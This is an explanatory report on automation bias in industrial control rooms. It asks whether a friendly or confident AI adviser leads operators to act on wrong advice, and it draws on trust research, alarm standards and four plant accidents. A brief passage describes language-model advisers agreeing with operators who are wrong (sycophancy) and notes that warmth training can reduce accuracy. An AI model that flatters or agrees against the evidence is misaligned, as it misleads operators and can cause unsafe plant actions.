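# Friendly and confident AI advisers and automation bias in industrial control rooms

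## Control rooms, alarms and AI advisers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Psychologists first studied it in aviation, but it can affect anyone who acts on a machine's output. Operators in the control rooms of refineries, chemical plants and power stations already work with thousands of automatic alarms, and some now also receive advice from AI systems that communicate in ordinary language. An adviser here means an automated system that gives a diagnosis or recommends an action but leaves the operator to act. An AI adviser can greet the operator, praise a decision or present a diagnosis as certain. The question is whether a warm or confident manner makes operators act on wrong advice more often, and how engineers can design and test an adviser so that operators defer to it only when they should.

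### The operator's work

In highly automated plants, one or two operators often run the entire process from a central room, according to *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, by human-factors consultants at Human Reliability. These operators sit for up to twelve hours at the screens of a distributed control system, the network of computers that reads the plant's sensors and moves its valves. Lee and Olsen (2025), in *Operator performance advances enable safer operations*, note that many manufacturers set their control-room design and operator workload when the plant started up, sometimes decades ago.

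On a quiet shift, automatic controllers make most of the adjustments. A controller compares a measurement, such as a temperature, with a target and changes a valve opening to close the gap. The operator follows trends, changes targets, works through written procedures for jobs such as starting a pump, and talks by radio to field operators, who walk the plant and can handle the equipment directly. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), written for a particle accelerator, explains that alarms exist because there are too many parameters and components for people to monitor.

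An upset looks different. For example, a reactor whose contents give off heat may be cooled by water running through a jacket around it, and the cooling-water valve may stick partly open. As the temperature climbs, the controller signals the valve to open further, but the valve does not move and the signal rises to its limit. An alarm sounds. If the temperature keeps climbing, an interlock (an automatic protective rule) may cut the feed, and the whole plant may then stop. *OperAItor* (2026), which puts language-model agents in charge of a simulated chemical process, has the same sequence of alarm, interlock and plant stop. In that simulation, as in a real plant, acknowledging an alarm changes nothing in the process, and one equipment fault can set off several alarms at once. An operator who treats each alarm as a separate problem will be responding to the effects of the fault instead of the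 fault itself.

Plants with automatic shutdown still need the operator's judgement. A shutdown interrupts production, restarting has its own hazards, and some protection depends on a person. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, covers alarms that a company counts as protection against a major accident even though a person must carry out the response. One class of these alarms reduces the risk by a factor of up to ten, and a stricter class by more than ten. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, objects that safety studies often assume a probability of 0.1 that the operator fails to respond correctly, without real justification. An AI adviser that changes how operators respond to alarms would also change the actual probability of failure, but the plant's safety study would not show that change.

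*Alarm Information in Fault Diagnosis* draws on interviews, questionnaires and observations of operators to divide the response to an alarm into six steps: observe, accept, analyse, investigate, correct and monitor. An AI adviser can shorten the analysis and investigation, but automation bias can lead operators to skip them. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guidance note from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, allows an operator only about ten minutes on average to evaluate the situation, act and see the measurement reverse direction. Some faults also cannot be fixed from the control room. In one scenario of *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a simulator study of alarm response, only a field operator could repair the cooling-water fault, and the researchers assumed that this would take until the eighteenth minute.

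### Alarms and alarm floods

Three documents set most of the industry's practice: the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682 and the British guide EEMUA 191. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) repeats the American standard's definition of an alarm as an audible or visible signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". Under this definition, a signal that requires no action from the operator should not be an alarm. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) accordingly treats alerts, events and prompts as separate functions.

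Operators do not agree on which alarms need a response. Atkinson had thirteen qualified operators go through the same simulated upset and rate its 28 alarms on a five-step scale from "action" to "nuisance". Their agreement was 0.175 on a coefficient where 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect reliability. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.67. Three of the alarms received all five ratings. The scale may explain some of the disagreement, since its middle steps ("check", "noted") have no obvious order. Still, the result suggests that alarms need considerable interpretation even from people with at least three years in the job, and an AI adviser would provide that interpretation.

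An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can assess them. Under the IChemE Safety Centre's working definition, a flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five. Floods happen because plant equipment is connected and because engineers usually choose alarm limits for normal running. When a large pump trips, flow falls downstream, levels rise upstream, and each unit that shuts down as a result sets off low-flow and low-pressure alarms about conditions that are expected after a shutdown. Faulty sensors add alarms that switch on and off repeatedly. The operator has to find the alarm that would identify the original failure among all the others.

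The Safety Centre collected the benchmarks in one table, from which the following figures come. They apply to one operator's console.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |
| Alarms left standing for a long period, such as a day | under 5 (ISA and IEC) or under 10 (EEMUA) | more than 20 |
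| Mix of priorities | about 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | no figure |

These numbers are based on the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191. ISA's 2026 list of standards still refers to the 2016 edition, although an ISA article on the committee responsible says that work on a third revision has begun. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), the current international edition, describes its technical changes as minor and as following the 2016 ISA text, so its targets are probably the same. EEMUA issued a fourth edition of its guide in November 2024, which grades alarm systems as robust, stable, reactive or overloaded. A site that works to that edition should take its figures from it rather than from the table above.

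The target of one alarm every ten minutes amounts to 72 in a twelve-hour shift and gives the operator the ten minutes that the Safety Centre allows for handling each one. At the threshold of a flood, the operator has one minute per alarm. A plant that is in flood 1% of the time spends about seven hours a month in that state. Averages hide such periods. An article in Chemical Engineering describes a system that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, just under the limit of 18 that would have required managers to act, but had long stretches in which the rate was unacceptable. Many plants also miss the target for the average. Atkinson used two to four alarms per ten minutes in his simulations because that was the industry average.

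The Safety Centre expects operators with a poor alarm system to give up on the alarms during an upset and look for the cause by other means. An AI adviser is an obvious alternative, and it would be most attractive when operators have the least time to check its advice.

### Four kinds of help

Operators can get several forms of automated help, which differ in how much they leave the operator to work out. An alarm signals that a measurement has crossed a limit. In the reactor example, it reads "reactor temperature high", and the operator has to find the cause and decide what to do. An automated diagnosis gives the cause, such as a stuck cooling-water valve. A recommended action, such as opening a bypass valve, may come without the diagnosis, which leaves the operator less to check it against. A language model can provide all of these and also answer questions, such as why the temperature is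 rising or whether the bypass is safe at the present load. It composes its answers from plant data, procedures and what it learned in training.

Engineers can review the text of every alarm before the plant starts, but not every reply that a language model might write, which depends partly on the question. An operator who asks "the valve has stuck, hasn't it?" may get agreement even if it has not, because the model tends to agree with users who are wrong, a fault researchers call sycophancy. The alarm benchmarks also do not count the model's replies, so a plant could halve its alarm rate while the adviser gives its operators just as much to read.

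### Automation bias and related errors

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, is the usual starting point for the psychology of automation bias. It attributes two kinds of error to this bias, and the reactor can illustrate both.

A commission error is acting on incorrect automated advice. For example, the adviser reports that the cooling valve has stuck and recommends opening the bypass. The valve has moved freely, but its position sensor has frozen. A separate flow meter shows plenty of water going to the jacket, but the operator does not look at it and opens the bypass. The extra cooling stalls the reaction, and unreacted feed builds up in the vessel and may later react all at once.

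An operator makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the automation did not report it. For example, a diagnosis program might list no faults on a reactor because the temperature sensor it depends on has drifted and reads low. Another screen shows the pressure rising, but the operator sees the empty fault list and never opens that screen.

Parasuraman and Manzey use "complacency" only when a person who is supposed to monitor an automated system checks it less often than some standard requires, and the system's performance visibly suffers. For example, an operator who compares two level gauges on a drum every half hour might stop doing so after the adviser has gone six months without a mistake. If a gauge then fails and the drum overfills unnoticed, the operator has been complacent under this definition.

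Reliance means acting on an adviser's output, whether or not the output is right. Overreliance means relying on an adviser more than its accuracy warrants, for example by treating one that is right four times in five as if it were always right. Reliance is not in itself an error, since an operator who follows correct advice without checking it saves several minutes. An experiment that supplies only correct advice therefore cannot detect overreliance.

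In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices show complacency and automation bias, that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. Complacency appeared mainly when other tasks competed for the person's attention. An alarm flood is an extreme case of competing tasks, so there is some reason to expect complacency in control rooms, although most of the review's evidence came from aviation and laboratory tasks.

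### Manner and accuracy

How warm an adviser sounds, how confident it sounds and how often it is right are separate matters. Warmth is friendliness in the wording: greetings, praise, empathy, encouragement. Confident wording presents a statement as certain, whatever the system's actual chance of being right. Accuracy is the share of its outputs that are correct. (For alarms a related figure is the positive predictive value, the probability that a real problem exists once the alarm has sounded.)

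An AI adviser's level of confidence could in principle help an operator judge how accurate its advice is, if the system hedged only when it was likely to be wrong. Warmth can't help in this way, because a friendly greeting is the same whether or not a valve has stuck. A designer can therefore remove the greeting without losing any information about the plant, but removing a hedge might lose some.

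The messages below recommend a response to the stuck valve in four manners.

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Cooling valve FV-101 has stuck at 35% open. Open bypass HV-102 to 20%. Send a field operator to inspect FV-101. |
| Warm | Hi Sam, you've kept the unit really steady tonight. Cooling valve FV-101 has stuck at 35% open. Open bypass HV-102 to 20%. Send a field operator to inspect FV-101. I know it's hectic, and you're handling it well. |
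| Confident | Cooling valve FV-101 has definitely stuck at 35% open. Open bypass HV-102 to 20%. Send a field operator to inspect FV-101. There is no doubt that this is the right response. |
| Hedged | Cooling valve FV-101 may have stuck at 35% open. It would probably be best to open bypass HV-102 to 20% and send a field operator to inspect FV-101. |

All four name the same valve, opening and two actions. If the position sensor has frozen, all four recommend the same mistake, which a glance at the flow meter would reveal. Any difference in how often operators check the meter would have to come from the wording.

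Even this small set of messages would be hard to compare in an experiment. The warm message is nearly twice as long as the neutral one, so it takes longer to read as well as being friendlier. The neutral message is a flat assertion, arguably closer to the confident version than to the hedged one. A hedge such as "the position sensor may have failed; compare the flow meter" would probably be more useful to an operator, but it also names a specific check, so an experimenter could not tell whether the tone or the extra information had helped.

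The goal is calibrated deference, which means following advice without checking it only when the chance and consequences of an error are small enough to justify skipping the check. The most direct measure of failure is the unsafe acceptance rate, the share of wrong recommendations that operators act on. A direct test of how an adviser's manner affects this rate would give working plant operators the same recommendations, some of them wrong, in different manners and compare the results. No known study has done this for an AI adviser's warmth. The existing evidence comes from accident reports, laboratory and simulator experiments with other kinds of automation, and tests of language models outside industry.

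## Why an adviser's manner could change what an operator checks

Psychologists who study trust doubt that people judge machines on evidence alone. An operator who did so would check the flow meter as often after the warm message as after the neutral one, but the psychologists' theories give some reason to expect tone to matter. They disagree about the direction of the effect, and good manners might even make an operator more careful.

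### How people come to trust a machine

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, and it also depends on workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in their own ability. An operator may distrust the adviser and still follow it because ten other alarms are waiting. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that trust explained only 5.8% of the variance in dermatologists' reliance on an AI system. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for counting what operators check.

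Lee and See describe three processes that produce trust. Analytic trust comes from reasoning about evidence, for example that the adviser has been right about valves nineteen times out of twenty, or that it reads the valve's position sensor but not the flow meter. Analogical trust comes from reputation, or from treating the adviser as one of a familiar kind, so an adviser that writes like the shift's best engineer may get some of the trust that the engineer has earned. Reputation can outweigh experience. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but a rumour that false alarms were rarer than they were counteracted the delay. Affective trust is a feeling, such as ease or unease, that can arise before the operator has reasoned about anything.

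Lee and See think that feeling influences reasoning more than the reverse. In their model, trust also affects which information a person selects and how they interpret it. An operator who feels comfortable with the adviser might therefore never open the screen with the flow meter, or might explain away a reading that contradicts the advice.

People probably rely more on analogy and feeling when a system is hard to analyse. A technician can test a high-level alarm by raising the level and listening for it, and an operator can know everything the alarm does. Nobody can test a language model that thoroughly, and its accuracy on one kind of fault is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, a 2004 article by Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Miller, applies this argument to automation etiquette, which covers how politely a machine communicates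 and when it interrupts. They argue that as automation becomes more complex, people become less able and less willing to observe everything it does or learn how it works, and other cues become more attractive.

They interpret the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty in this way. The ship's autopilot lost its satellite signal when an antenna cable frayed, and the display gave no prominent warning. A human navigator would have told the officers, so they took the absence of a message to mean that all was well. (The official investigation blamed overreliance on the automation and inadequate training, which is compatible with this explanation but does not confirm it.)

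People also trust systems for features unrelated to how well they work. Among the studies that Lee and See review, a research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author and less trustworthy with an informal one. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. These studies changed appearance rather than tone, but another finding concerns wording. Software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this" appealed to dominant people, while "Perhaps you should do this" appealed to submissive ones. If operators differ in the same way, confident wording could make some of them check less and others check more, and these effects could cancel out in an experiment that reported only the average.

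Most of the theory comes from research on trust between people, and Lee and See warn against assuming that it transfers to automation. In one experiment they cite, participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand over control of a pump, in one condition to an automatic controller and in another to what they believed was a second operator. The same controller ran the pump both times. Trust was more closely related to the decision to hand over control when participants thought they were dealing with automation, possibly because they felt solely responsible for what a machine did but felt they shared responsibility with a colleague. A change in trust may affect reliance on a machine more than reliance on a person.

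### Social responses to computers

Tone can affect trust in these ways only if people respond to a computer's manners at least partly as they would to a person's. Reeves and Nass (1996) argue in *The Media Equation* that people do this automatically, without believing that the computer has feelings. In one of their experiments, twenty-two people used a computer that displayed only text and buttons. It presented twenty facts, gave a test and then praised its own teaching. Half the participants then rated its performance on the same machine, and half on another machine across the room. Those who answered on the same machine rated it better on twenty of twenty-two adjectives, just as people are kinder about someone's work when that person is the one asking. All the participants used computers daily, and all said afterwards that they would not change an evaluation to be polite to a computer.

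Reeves and Nass accept that people can treat a computer as just a tool, but they say this takes effort and that people tend not to manage it when they are tired or when other things compete for their attention. Both conditions apply to an operator handling an alarm flood near the end of a twelve-hour shift.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people and the original scripts, but did not find the same effect. In the first study, average ratings were 5.6 when people rated a computer on that same computer and 4.5 when they used another one; Heyselaar found 5.7 in both cases. One explanation is that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. Another is that today's participants assume all computers share data and so were polite to both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication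 with LLMs* argues that social responses should still apply to language models, which are newer than desktop computers and give more social cues. This is plausible, but *One size fits all?* found that people treated robots less considerately than humans, even though robots also give social cues. If novelty is the explanation, a warm adviser might affect operators in its first month but not in its second year, and a one-day experiment would overstate the risk. Both politeness experiments also measured how people rated a computer, which is different from whether they follow its advice.

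In *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, a 2007 review, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick identify warmth and competence as the two main dimensions on which people judge others. Warmth concerns a person's intentions, and competence concerns their ability to carry those intentions out. People judge warmth first and give it more weight. In *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023) found in nine studies with 3,300 participants that people judge AI systems on the same two dimensions. These judgements predicted how willing participants were to cooperate with an AI system in a game. Friendly wording is only one of the things that might make an adviser seem warm.

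Friendly wording could increase reliance through the halo effect, the tendency to assume that a person with one good quality has others. An operator might take an adviser's friendliness as a sign that its diagnoses are accurate. The effect may be small, though, because perceived warmth and competence are only modestly correlated. Fiske and colleagues also argue that people treat warm behaviour as weak evidence about character, and unfriendly behaviour as strong evidence, because they know anyone can be pleasant when it suits them. If operators judge advisers in the same way, rudeness should lower trust by more than friendliness raises it. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need a neutral adviser as well as a friendly one and a rude one.

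People judge groups differently, often seeing a whole group as warm but incompetent or as competent but cold. An operator who thinks of friendly chatbots as a group might therefore trust a cheerful adviser less than a plain one.

Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, measured trust with small sums of money. Each of 400 participants received ten tokens and chose how many to send to another player. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the other player could return all, some or none of it. Participants sent an average of 6.3 tokens to an AI player that "wants what's best for you" and 3.5 to one that wanted what was best for itself. Skill had a much smaller effect. Across human and AI players, participants sent an average of 5.6 tokens to highly skilled players and 4.9 to unskilled ones.

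The participants read a one-line description of the other player's intentions, and no player wrote anything friendly. Those intentions also decide whether the money comes back in this game, and the other player's skill hardly matters. An adviser's skill matters far more to an operator who needs to know whether a valve has stuck. The results therefore do not show that friendly wording would outweigh accuracy in a control room.

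### When a check is worth making

Whether an operator can afford to skip a check depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the advice is right
- *c*, the cost of a check, including time taken from other work
- *d*, the probability that the check reveals an error if there is one
- *L*, the loss from acting on wrong advice

An operator who acts without checking has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. An operator who checks pays *c*, and still suffers the loss if the advice is wrong and the check misses it, which makes the expected total *c* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*. The second figure is lower than the first when

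(1 − *p*)*dL* > *c*.

Under calibrated deference, an operator checks when the inequality holds and otherwise acts on the advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check costs *c*, a mistake costs 1,000*c*, and a check catches 80% of errors. An operator who believes the advice is right 99% of the time expects a check to save 0.01 × 0.8 × 1,000*c*, or 8*c*, and should check. At 99.9%, the expected saving is only 0.8*c*, less than the check costs, so the operator should act without checking. The break-even point is 99.875%. A rise of less than one percentage point in how reliable the adviser seems can therefore end checking altogether. If the adviser is actually right 99% of the time, each skipped check then costs the plant an average of 7*c*.

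Experience would correct such a belief very slowly. An adviser that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of giving a hundred correct recommendations in a row. To rule out an accuracy below the break-even point with 95% confidence, an operator would need to see about 2,400 recommendations without an error, which would take nearly 500 shifts at five a shift. Operators do not have enough evidence to tell 99% from 99.9%, so their belief has to come partly from something else, which could include tone. Lee and See also note that people monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults.

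Workload changes how much an operator gives up by making a check. Thirty seconds spent on the flow meter matters little on a quiet shift, but at the threshold of an alarm flood it is half the time available for the next alarm. If *c* becomes ten times as large and *L* stays the same, the break-even point falls to 98.75%, and an operator who believes the adviser is 99% accurate should now skip the check. A drop in checking during a flood is not in itself evidence of automation bias.

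Lee and See mention a similar idea from the engineering psychologist Neville Moray, who described monitoring as "eutactic" when it balances the effort of looking against the probability of a failure. People do not always achieve that balance. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compared how participants in a flight simulation divided their attention with the most efficient way of doing so, and found that constant, highly reliable automation was associated with less efficient monitoring.

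The rule leaves out the possibility that a check misleads the operator. A faulty flow meter, for example, might cause an operator to reject correct advice. If this happens with probability *f* and causes a loss of *M*, checking adds an expected loss of *pfM*. Most advice is correct, so even a small *f* matters. If *f* is 2% and *M* is 100*c*, the added loss is about 2*c*. Telling operators to check more therefore helps only if they have a reliable instrument to check against.

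### Two ways to cause more unsafe actions

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong and *a* the unsafe acceptance rate. The number of unsafe actions per recommendation is *e* × *a*. A friendly tone could raise *a* by making operators check less. Training a language model to be warm can also make it less accurate, which could raise *e*.

Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong and operators act on 30% of the wrong ones. Unsafe actions then follow 1.5% of recommendations. If a warmer model gives wrong advice 8% of the time, the rate rises to 2.4%, even though the operators behave as before.

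A change in the operators' behaviour could produce the same increase. If they follow advice unless a check reveals an error, and a check catches 80% of errors, then an unsafe acceptance rate of 30% means that they check 87.5% of wrong recommendations, because 1 − 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.3. If warm wording reduced the share they check to 65%, the unsafe acceptance rate would be 48%, and unsafe actions would again reach 2.4% with the model's accuracy unchanged. Both changes together would raise unsafe actions to 3.84%, more than two and a half times the original figure.

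A plant that counted only unsafe actions could not tell which change had happened, and the remedies differ. Rewording the messages might restore checking but would not make the diagnoses more accurate. A study that gives people identical recommendations in different tones measures only *a*, and a test of a model's answers measures only *e*. Multiplying results from these separate studies can mislead, because operators who notice that an adviser has become less accurate may start to check it more.

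### Competing predictions

If the halo effect applies, friendliness should make operators overestimate an adviser's accuracy and so check less. Parasuraman and Miller's work suggests that good etiquette could instead help operators check more. For them, good etiquette includes waiting until the operator has finished a step and not asking for something the operator is already doing. This leaves more attention for checking, which means a lower *c* in the rule above. In their small flight-simulator experiment, diagnosis was better with the more patient system. This second prediction applies more to the timing of messages than to their wording. Greetings and compliments take time to read and could raise *c* slightly.

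Rudeness might increase reliance even while it reduces trust. An adviser that interrupts and nags adds to the operator's workload. In their 1997 paper on the use and misuse of automation, Parasuraman and Riley list workload among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. An irritated operator handling several other alarms may accept a recommendation just to dismiss it.

Trained operators may ignore tone. They know the plant, they have written procedures, and after a few shifts they may read a greeting from software as boilerplate. Heyselaar's result fits this prediction. But the experienced computer users in Reeves and Nass's experiments responded socially, and experts are as open to complacency as novices. Lee and See cite an experiment in which even highly experienced pilots, busy with other tasks, missed failures of reliable automation. The evidence is not conclusive, but training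 seems more likely to weaken the effect of tone than to remove it.

| Prediction | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Friendliness makes operators overestimate accuracy | With a friendly adviser, operators give higher estimates of its accuracy, look at fewer independent instruments and act on more wrong advice |
| Good manners free attention for checking | With a patient adviser, operators check more and act on less wrong advice, mainly when they have other tasks to do |
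| Rudeness adds workload and so increases reliance | With a rude adviser, operators report less trust but check less and act on more wrong advice, and their other work suffers |
| Trained operators ignore tone | Tone changes how often novices check but not how often operators do |

The last of these needs a large study, because a small one could easily miss a real effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the unsafe acceptance rate from 30% to 48%, researchers would need about 110 wrong recommendations in each condition, and more if each operator received several. They would also have to include correct recommendations, to tell whether operators had become better at recognising the adviser's mistakes or just more suspicious of all its advice.

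## Accident reports and AI assistants in use at plants

Operators acted on false indications long before AI advisers existed. In four well-known accidents, at a nuclear power station, two refineries and a fuel depot, an instrument or display showed the state of the plant incorrectly and nobody found out in time. The investigations are good evidence that an unchecked indication can lead to an accident, but weaker evidence that operators' trust in the indications was the cause, because the operators were also dealing with broken equipment, poor displays or too many alarms.

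### Three Mile Island, 1979

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor's cooling water heated up, its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The reactor shut down automatically. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of the cooling system's capacity, escaped through the valve and a line the operators were using to drain the system.

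During the accident at Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel indicated that the relief valve had closed when it was stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent, and that the operators relied on it and did not heed other indications. The light had been added after an incident a year earlier in which the relief valve also stuck open.

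Other evidence pointed to a leak. The pipe that carried water away from the valve reached 285°F, and one of the plant's emergency procedures gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, attributed the heat to a slight valve leak that usually kept the pipe at nearly 200°F, and to the relief valve having opened earlier, as intended. At 4:11 a.m. an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor's containment building, and the operators did not connect that with the valve either. This fits Lee and See's model, in which trust affects how people interpret what they see. But the plant had a history of hot readings, and a crew that did not trust the light might have explained the temperature the same way.

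The operators caused most of the damage by cutting the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They did this because an accurate instrument showed the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor. They took this to mean that the system held too much water, which their training had taught them to avoid. The level was a poor guide to how much water the system held, because water was leaving through the relief valve at the top of the tank, and steam forming in the reactor soon pushed more water in. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the supply alone, even with the relief valve stuck open.

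The block valve, a backup, could have stopped the leak at any time. At about six o'clock, a representative of the reactor's manufacturer asked on a conference call whether anyone had closed it. The operators closed it at 6:22, perhaps because of his question. One of them, Edward Frederick, gave two other accounts: that a supervisor from the next shift suggested it, and that the crew could think of nothing else to try. Probably nobody had thought of this check earlier, though it was worth making even for someone nearly certain that the light was right, because closing the valve took little effort and an unnoticed leak could destroy the core.

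### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The staff spent the next few hours trying to keep part of the refinery running. A valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, but the control system showed it as open, so the operators kept pumping liquid into a vessel that could not empty. The liquid eventually overfilled the drum that protected the flare, where the refinery burned off waste gas, and a corroded pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people had minor injuries.

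*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the Health and Safety Executive, gives the excessive number of alarms as one reason why the operators' response was less effective, and also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every two to three seconds. This is about 25 times the rate at which an alarm flood begins. Nobody could have assessed them all, and one of them was the alarm for the flare drum.

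The false valve indication and the alarm flood contributed to the accident at different times. The indication explains why the vessel filled, and the flood helps explain why the operators did not notice where the liquid had gone. Their failure to check in the final minutes was not overreliance, because they had no time to check. But the storm had struck hours earlier, and a display showing flow into and out of the vessel side by side might have exposed the false indication during that time.

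### Texas City, 2005

The most detailed account of operators trusting a false reading is the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), the American agency that investigates chemical accidents. The report covers an explosion at a BP refinery in Texas on 23 March 2005 that killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a unit after maintenance and pumped flammable liquid into a distillation tower for more than three hours without removing any.

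The tower was 170 feet tall, but its level instrument covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. During the night the crew filled the tower until the reading was 99%, and one high-level alarm sounded. A second, independent alarm should have sounded but did not. The liquid had risen to 13 feet, four feet above the instrument's range. The written procedure called for a reading of 50%, but operators usually kept it higher because the level tended to drop during start-up, and too low a level could shut down the furnace.

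The operator who took over the control screens in the morning saw 97% and considered it normal. He believed that he had instructions not to send the tower's heavier product to storage, so he closed the outlet valve. He thought the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the instrument's range, and it did:

| Time | Reading | Height implied by the reading | Actual height |
|---|---|---|---|
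| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The reading fell because liquid had covered the instrument. Once covered, an instrument of this type responds to the liquid's density, which dropped as the furnace heated the tower. The operator expected the level to fall during heating, so the false reading agreed with his experience. A reading that jumped about or stuck at 100% might have made him suspicious.

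The operator's own screens held evidence that the reported fall in the tower's level was wrong. At 10:10 a.m. they showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving, which implied that about 660 barrels an hour were accumulating somewhere. Even the outflow figure was false, because the outlet valve was shut. But the screen that showed the flow out did not show the flow in, so the operator would have had to find the other number and do the subtraction. He could not send someone to check the level because the sight glass, a window for viewing it directly, had been unreadable for years, and he knew it.

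At 12:41 p.m. the pressure in the tower rose. The crew blamed overheating, which had caused high pressure in earlier start-ups, and reduced the heat. The operator, now worried that nothing was leaving the tower, also began to open the outlet valve. This would have been sensible at the liquid level he believed he had. But the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed. The liquid in the tower swelled, and at 1:14 p.m. it spilled over the top, six minutes before the explosion.

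### Buncefield, 2005

In the early hours of 11 December 2005, a pipeline was delivering petrol to a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire when the tank's level gauge stuck. The displayed level stayed the same while the tank filled. The ordinary high-level alarms used the same gauge, so they did not sound. An independent switch at the top of the tank should have raised an alarm and stopped the flow, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the right position. The petrol overflowed, and the vapour exploded at about six in the morning. More than forty people were injured, but nobody died.

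Like the officers of the Royal Majesty, the operators received no warning of a problem and had no obvious reason to look for one. They made an omission error by not noticing that the level reading stayed the same while petrol was still arriving. Too much faith in the gauge is too simple an explanation, because it had stuck fourteen times since the end of August. The operators may have counted on the alarms or the switch to catch what the gauge missed. Each safeguard can make people less careful about the others, and a plant that adds an AI adviser as an extra check could have the same problem.

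Drawing on the official report on Buncefield, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) also note in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* that the depot's overlapping screens made some critical alarms hard to identify and that the procedures for filling the tank lacked detail.

### What the accidents have in common

If an operator's trust had been the only problem, little of what happened in the four accidents would have occurred. The table lists the other problems at each site.

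| Accident | Overload | Maintenance | Staffing, training and procedures | Missing or obscured information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | More than 100 alarms early on, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones | A fault that probably stopped the pumps had occurred at least twice before | Training and the procedure for this kind of leak were inadequate | No indication of the valve's real position; several instruments went off their scales |
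| Milford Haven | 275 alarms in eleven minutes | Plant and instruments were poorly maintained | Staff kept the unit running when it should have been shut down | No overview of the process on the screens |
| Texas City | One operator for three units, but no alarm flood before the explosion | Supervisors postponed repairs to the level instrument | No extra operator for the start-up; 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row | No other working level indication; inflow and outflow on separate screens |
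| Buncefield | Extra effort to move between screens | A gauge that stuck repeatedly and a switch that did not work | Filling procedures lacked detail | Overlapping screens obscured some alarms |

Greater suspicion would have helped operators more at some sites than at others. At Three Mile Island, closing a single valve would have ended the leak, and at Buncefield, checking the level trend would have given operators reason to suspect a problem. At Texas City, suspicion would have helped only if the operator had also thought to compare the flows. The CSB argues that an inquiry that stops at operators' and supervisors' mistakes misses causes whose removal would prevent more accidents, such as BP's cost-cutting and its habit of running equipment until it failed.

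Accident reports cannot show how often operators trust a false reading. Investigators start with a disaster, so they rarely see the shifts on which an operator accepted a false reading and nothing happened, or checked it and fixed the problem. The same four accidents could have happened whether operators acted on 1% of false readings or half of them. To calculate the unsafe acceptance rate, researchers would need the total number of false readings.

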